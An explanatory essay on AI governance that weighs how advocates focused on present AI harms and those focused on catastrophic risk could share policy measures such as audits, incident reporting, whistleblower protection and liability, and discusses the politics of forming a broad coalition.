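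Prunkl and Whittlestone used two of their four questions to map AI's effects by how advanced the system is and how far into the future the effects reach. They thought researchers had neglected the lasting effects of fairly ordinary systems, and chose that area for their own work. For example, software that collects a lot of data could permanently change what people expect to keep private. A law against such effects would protect people now and later, and people could support it without predicting superintelligence.

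*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) makes the proposal that requires the least agreement. It borrows the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people support the same rule for different reasons and leave those reasons unsettled. This makes sense when a decision is urgent and the underlying dispute is far from resolved. One of the paper's examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The philosopher Jacques Maritain told of a meeting where people with violently opposed ideologies agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why.

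Stix and Maas expected similar agreements on military AI, disinformation, surveillance and norms for publishing risky research. For example, one person may oppose surveillance because it violates privacy today, and another because they fear that a government with good enough tools could impose its values on every later generation.

They also argue from history that united experts have more influence on governments. In the 1950s and 1960s, a united group of scientists opposed to ballistic missile defences persuaded important officials, which prepared the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers had a bitter public dispute in 2003 and may have missed a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly. A few cases cannot show that unity caused these outcomes, but the missile scientists did have the advantage of wanting one specific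 thing.

Stix and Maas admit that the kind of agreement they propose may break down when a new question arises, or cut short an argument that would have led both sides to a better policy. It may also be too vague to matter. Everyone can agree that developers should be responsible, but a certification scheme with named safety tests would require something of them.

### Whether present harms make catastrophe more likely

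Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that his concerns differed from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Some researchers reject that separation because they think present harms could help cause a catastrophe. If they are right, people who fear a catastrophe have their own reason to reduce those harms.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that may not end humanity itself but makes that outcome more likely, or leaves people less able to respond. War between great powers is the usual example. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) think today's AI could have this effect by making states more hostile to one another. Governments in an arms race may neglect safety and come closer to using nuclear or biological weapons. AI could also damage public debate. If social media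 algorithms spread falsehoods and deepen political divisions, parliaments may fail to pass urgent laws and fewer people may accept a vaccine in a pandemic.

In their diagram of these connections, tension between states affects five of six sources of existential risk, while surveillance of citizens affects only one, a lasting dictatorship. They say that conclusions drawn from these counts are speculative, because one strong connection could matter more than five weak ones.

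Some of the connections look weak. In 2023, researchers working with Meta reported experiments on Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 American election. Seeing posts in date order for three months, instead of in an order chosen by an algorithm, did not measurably change how polarised users were. A longer trial might have found an effect. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also cite an estimate that training one language model produced 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, but Google researchers reported in 2021 that this estimate was about 88 times too high.

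In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system suddenly destroys or cripples humanity, with an "accumulative" one, in which AI gradually weakens institutions, economies and trust until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

She imagines the world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has made people afraid to speak freely. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets collapse, people riot, and disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

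Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, so a failure in one place can quickly affect everyone, as covid-19 did. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can spread, but economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Her scenario also depends on a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids. A government worried about that could protect its grid without first restoring public trust.

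Anyone who accepts the accumulative account has a reason to see laws against fraud or surveillance as addressing long-term risk too, but the size of the effect still matters. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5%. A law against disinformation that cut that chance by a fiftieth would lower it by 0.1 percentage points, while a law on testing frontier models that cut it by a fifth would lower it by a full point. Someone worried only about catastrophe would welcome both but put most of her effort into the testing law. Neither Kasirzadeh nor Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen estimate effects like these.

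### Measures that can help with both

The table shows what each side could gain from eight measures.

| Measure | Against present harms | Against long-term risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Find biased or unsafe software | Check how developers test and protect frontier models |
| Incident reports | Reveal injuries and faults | Reveal break-ins and near misses before something worse |
| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff report harm their company hides | Lets staff report dangerous models that outsiders have not seen |
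| Liability | Compensates victims | Gives companies a reason to take care, up to what they can pay |
| Computing thresholds | Very little | Pick out the most capable models |
| Limits on open-weight models | Fewer tools for abusers, but less outside scrutiny | Prevent copies that nobody can recall |
| A pause in development | Delays new harms and leaves existing software in use | Gives researchers time, if rivals stop too |
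| Data-centre bans | Help the neighbours | Little, unless they make computing power scarce |

Audits for bias and audits for catastrophic risk require different work. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have automated hiring tools audited before using them. The auditor uses statistics and a record of past decisions to compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. To check whether a frontier model can help someone make a pathogen, an auditor needs biologists, secure facilities and access to the model before release.

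A single law could set rules for auditors' independence and access, and list what they must examine. California's new register could support both kinds of auditor, but Illinois's audits won't help someone rejected by biased software. Employers can also easily avoid an audit rule. In New York City, researchers who checked 391 employers found that only 18 had published audit reports, partly because the law lets employers decide whether it applies to their software.

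The usefulness of incident reporting depends on how the law defines an incident. The European Union's AI Act defines it broadly enough for both concerns, including deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But a woman rejected for a job by software cannot tell from that one decision whether the software rejects too many women. Finding out requires comparing thousands of decisions, which an audit is better suited to do. Reporting works better for harm that happens at a particular moment, such as a break-in by an AI agent or a chatbot encouraging a child's suicidal thoughts.

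Whistleblower protection comes closest to what Stix and Maas had in mind. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies not to punish staff who raise concerns about risk. Their letter named dangers ranging from the entrenchment of existing inequalities to human extinction, and signers didn't have to rank them. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A law that protected reports of any serious danger from AI would therefore help both sides. One that protected only reports of catastrophic risk would leave out an employee who discovered that her company's software discriminated, unless another law protected her.

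Liability works best when a victim can show what caused the harm and sue someone who can pay. One job applicant sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminated against him. But a catastrophe could cost far more than any company owns. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and its model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is $5 billion. Shareholders would have no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. This would make companies pay for some of the risk before a catastrophe that might leave no one to sue them.

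### Measures on which the two sides part

Computing power is a reasonable sign that a model is capable, but it doesn't show whether software is fair. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would commit another crime. Anyone could calculate the formula by hand, so a computing threshold would never apply to it. People concerned about such predictions have no reason to oppose a threshold for frontier models, but they may object if legislators pass one and assume they have dealt with AI.

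Limits on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, divide people who worry about present harms. Abusers have used downloadable image generators to make sexual pictures of children on their own computers, where no company can stop them. But researchers also use open models to look for faults, and small companies use them to avoid depending on a few large ones. Stix and Maas hoped for agreement on norms for publishing risky AI research. That would be easier than agreeing on a legal ban, because researchers would only have to think carefully about misuse. A law that required testing before release and blocked only models with specified dangerous abilities might keep more support from both sides.

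A pause in development would do little about software already in use. In March 2026, protesters in San Francisco made a milder request, asking the heads of AI companies to commit to pausing if everyone else does. This promise is easier to make than an unconditional one because a company would not have to pause until its rivals agreed, but until then the promise would help neither side.

If a town votes to ban a planned data centre and the company builds it in another town, the first town avoids the noise and water use, and the new neighbours get them instead. Any model the company trains there is just as dangerous as it would have been in the first town.

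National legislators could connect the two concerns by making permits for the largest data centres depend on their effect on local electricity bills and on safety tests for the models trained there. Residents and safety advocates would then have separate reasons to defend the same system. But a national regulator would have to judge the tests, because a town's planning board could not.

### Whether to build a broad coalition

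Safety groups have too few supporters, which is the main argument for working with people who have other complaints about AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) estimates that the San Francisco protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that conversations about extinction will not get hundreds of people to a protest, but that conversations about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will. About half of the crowd at the London march a month earlier were campaigners on existing harms, which supports his claim.

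McCoy also argues that safety advocates cannot match the industry's money, so they need allies who can withhold votes, labour or business. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and worries mainly about extinction, describes the other issues as "side roads" to his destination.

Anton Leicht fears that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints will eventually drop existential risk, because other demands attract bigger crowds. Transformer replies that existential risk already ranks last in surveys of public concerns about AI, so it may need a coalition to get attention at all. This argument is stronger for public campaigns than for lawmaking, where safety advocates had expertise and access before they had many allies.

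Leicht's fear has not come true in Congress so far. The FRONTIER Act kept its rules on catastrophic risk despite the campaign against its earlier draft, but catastrophic risk was the bill's main subject. A harder test would be a bill on both chatbots and frontier models that legislators had to shorten to get it passed.

Safety advocates could also lose credibility by adding causes. An essay posted online in 2026 describes an imaginary astronomer who warns that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, but who also comments constantly on housing policy. People would start to doubt the warning. According to the essay, safety advocates do the same when they post about immigration or the Middle East, and they drive away people who might agree with them about AI. This is a good reason to keep a campaign's list of demands short, but a much weaker reason to leave out biased hiring software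 or harmful chatbots, which are also problems with AI.

New allies can do damage in other ways. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he called burning down AI laboratories a "proper reaction" to the race. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want the work shut down. But a group that talks only about extinction can attract extremists too. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The man police arrested had written about existential risk and posted in PauseAI's public chat. PauseAI condemned the attack.

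People who work on present harms have their own reasons to refuse an alliance with safety advocates. Many safety advocates have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A former Biden official told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil". In 2024, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that effective altruism belongs to a group of ideologies that have roots in eugenics and drive the race to build general AI. Someone who believes this would not want to lend her reputation to safety groups.

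Some people within AI safety share this distrust. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains people to make videos about AI safety, doubts that people can design a solution that benefits those like him while giving them no voice. A safety group could not answer either complaint just by adding "bias" to its list of concerns.

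In an incompletely theorized agreement, each partner has to trust the other to stay after getting what it wants, even if neither trusts the other's motives. Safety groups could show good faith by spending money and lobbying time on a measure that mainly helps others, such as audits of hiring software. Both sides could also insist on combining their measures in one bill, so that neither could pass its own half and leave. The combined bill would have more supporters, but it would also face the opponents of each half.
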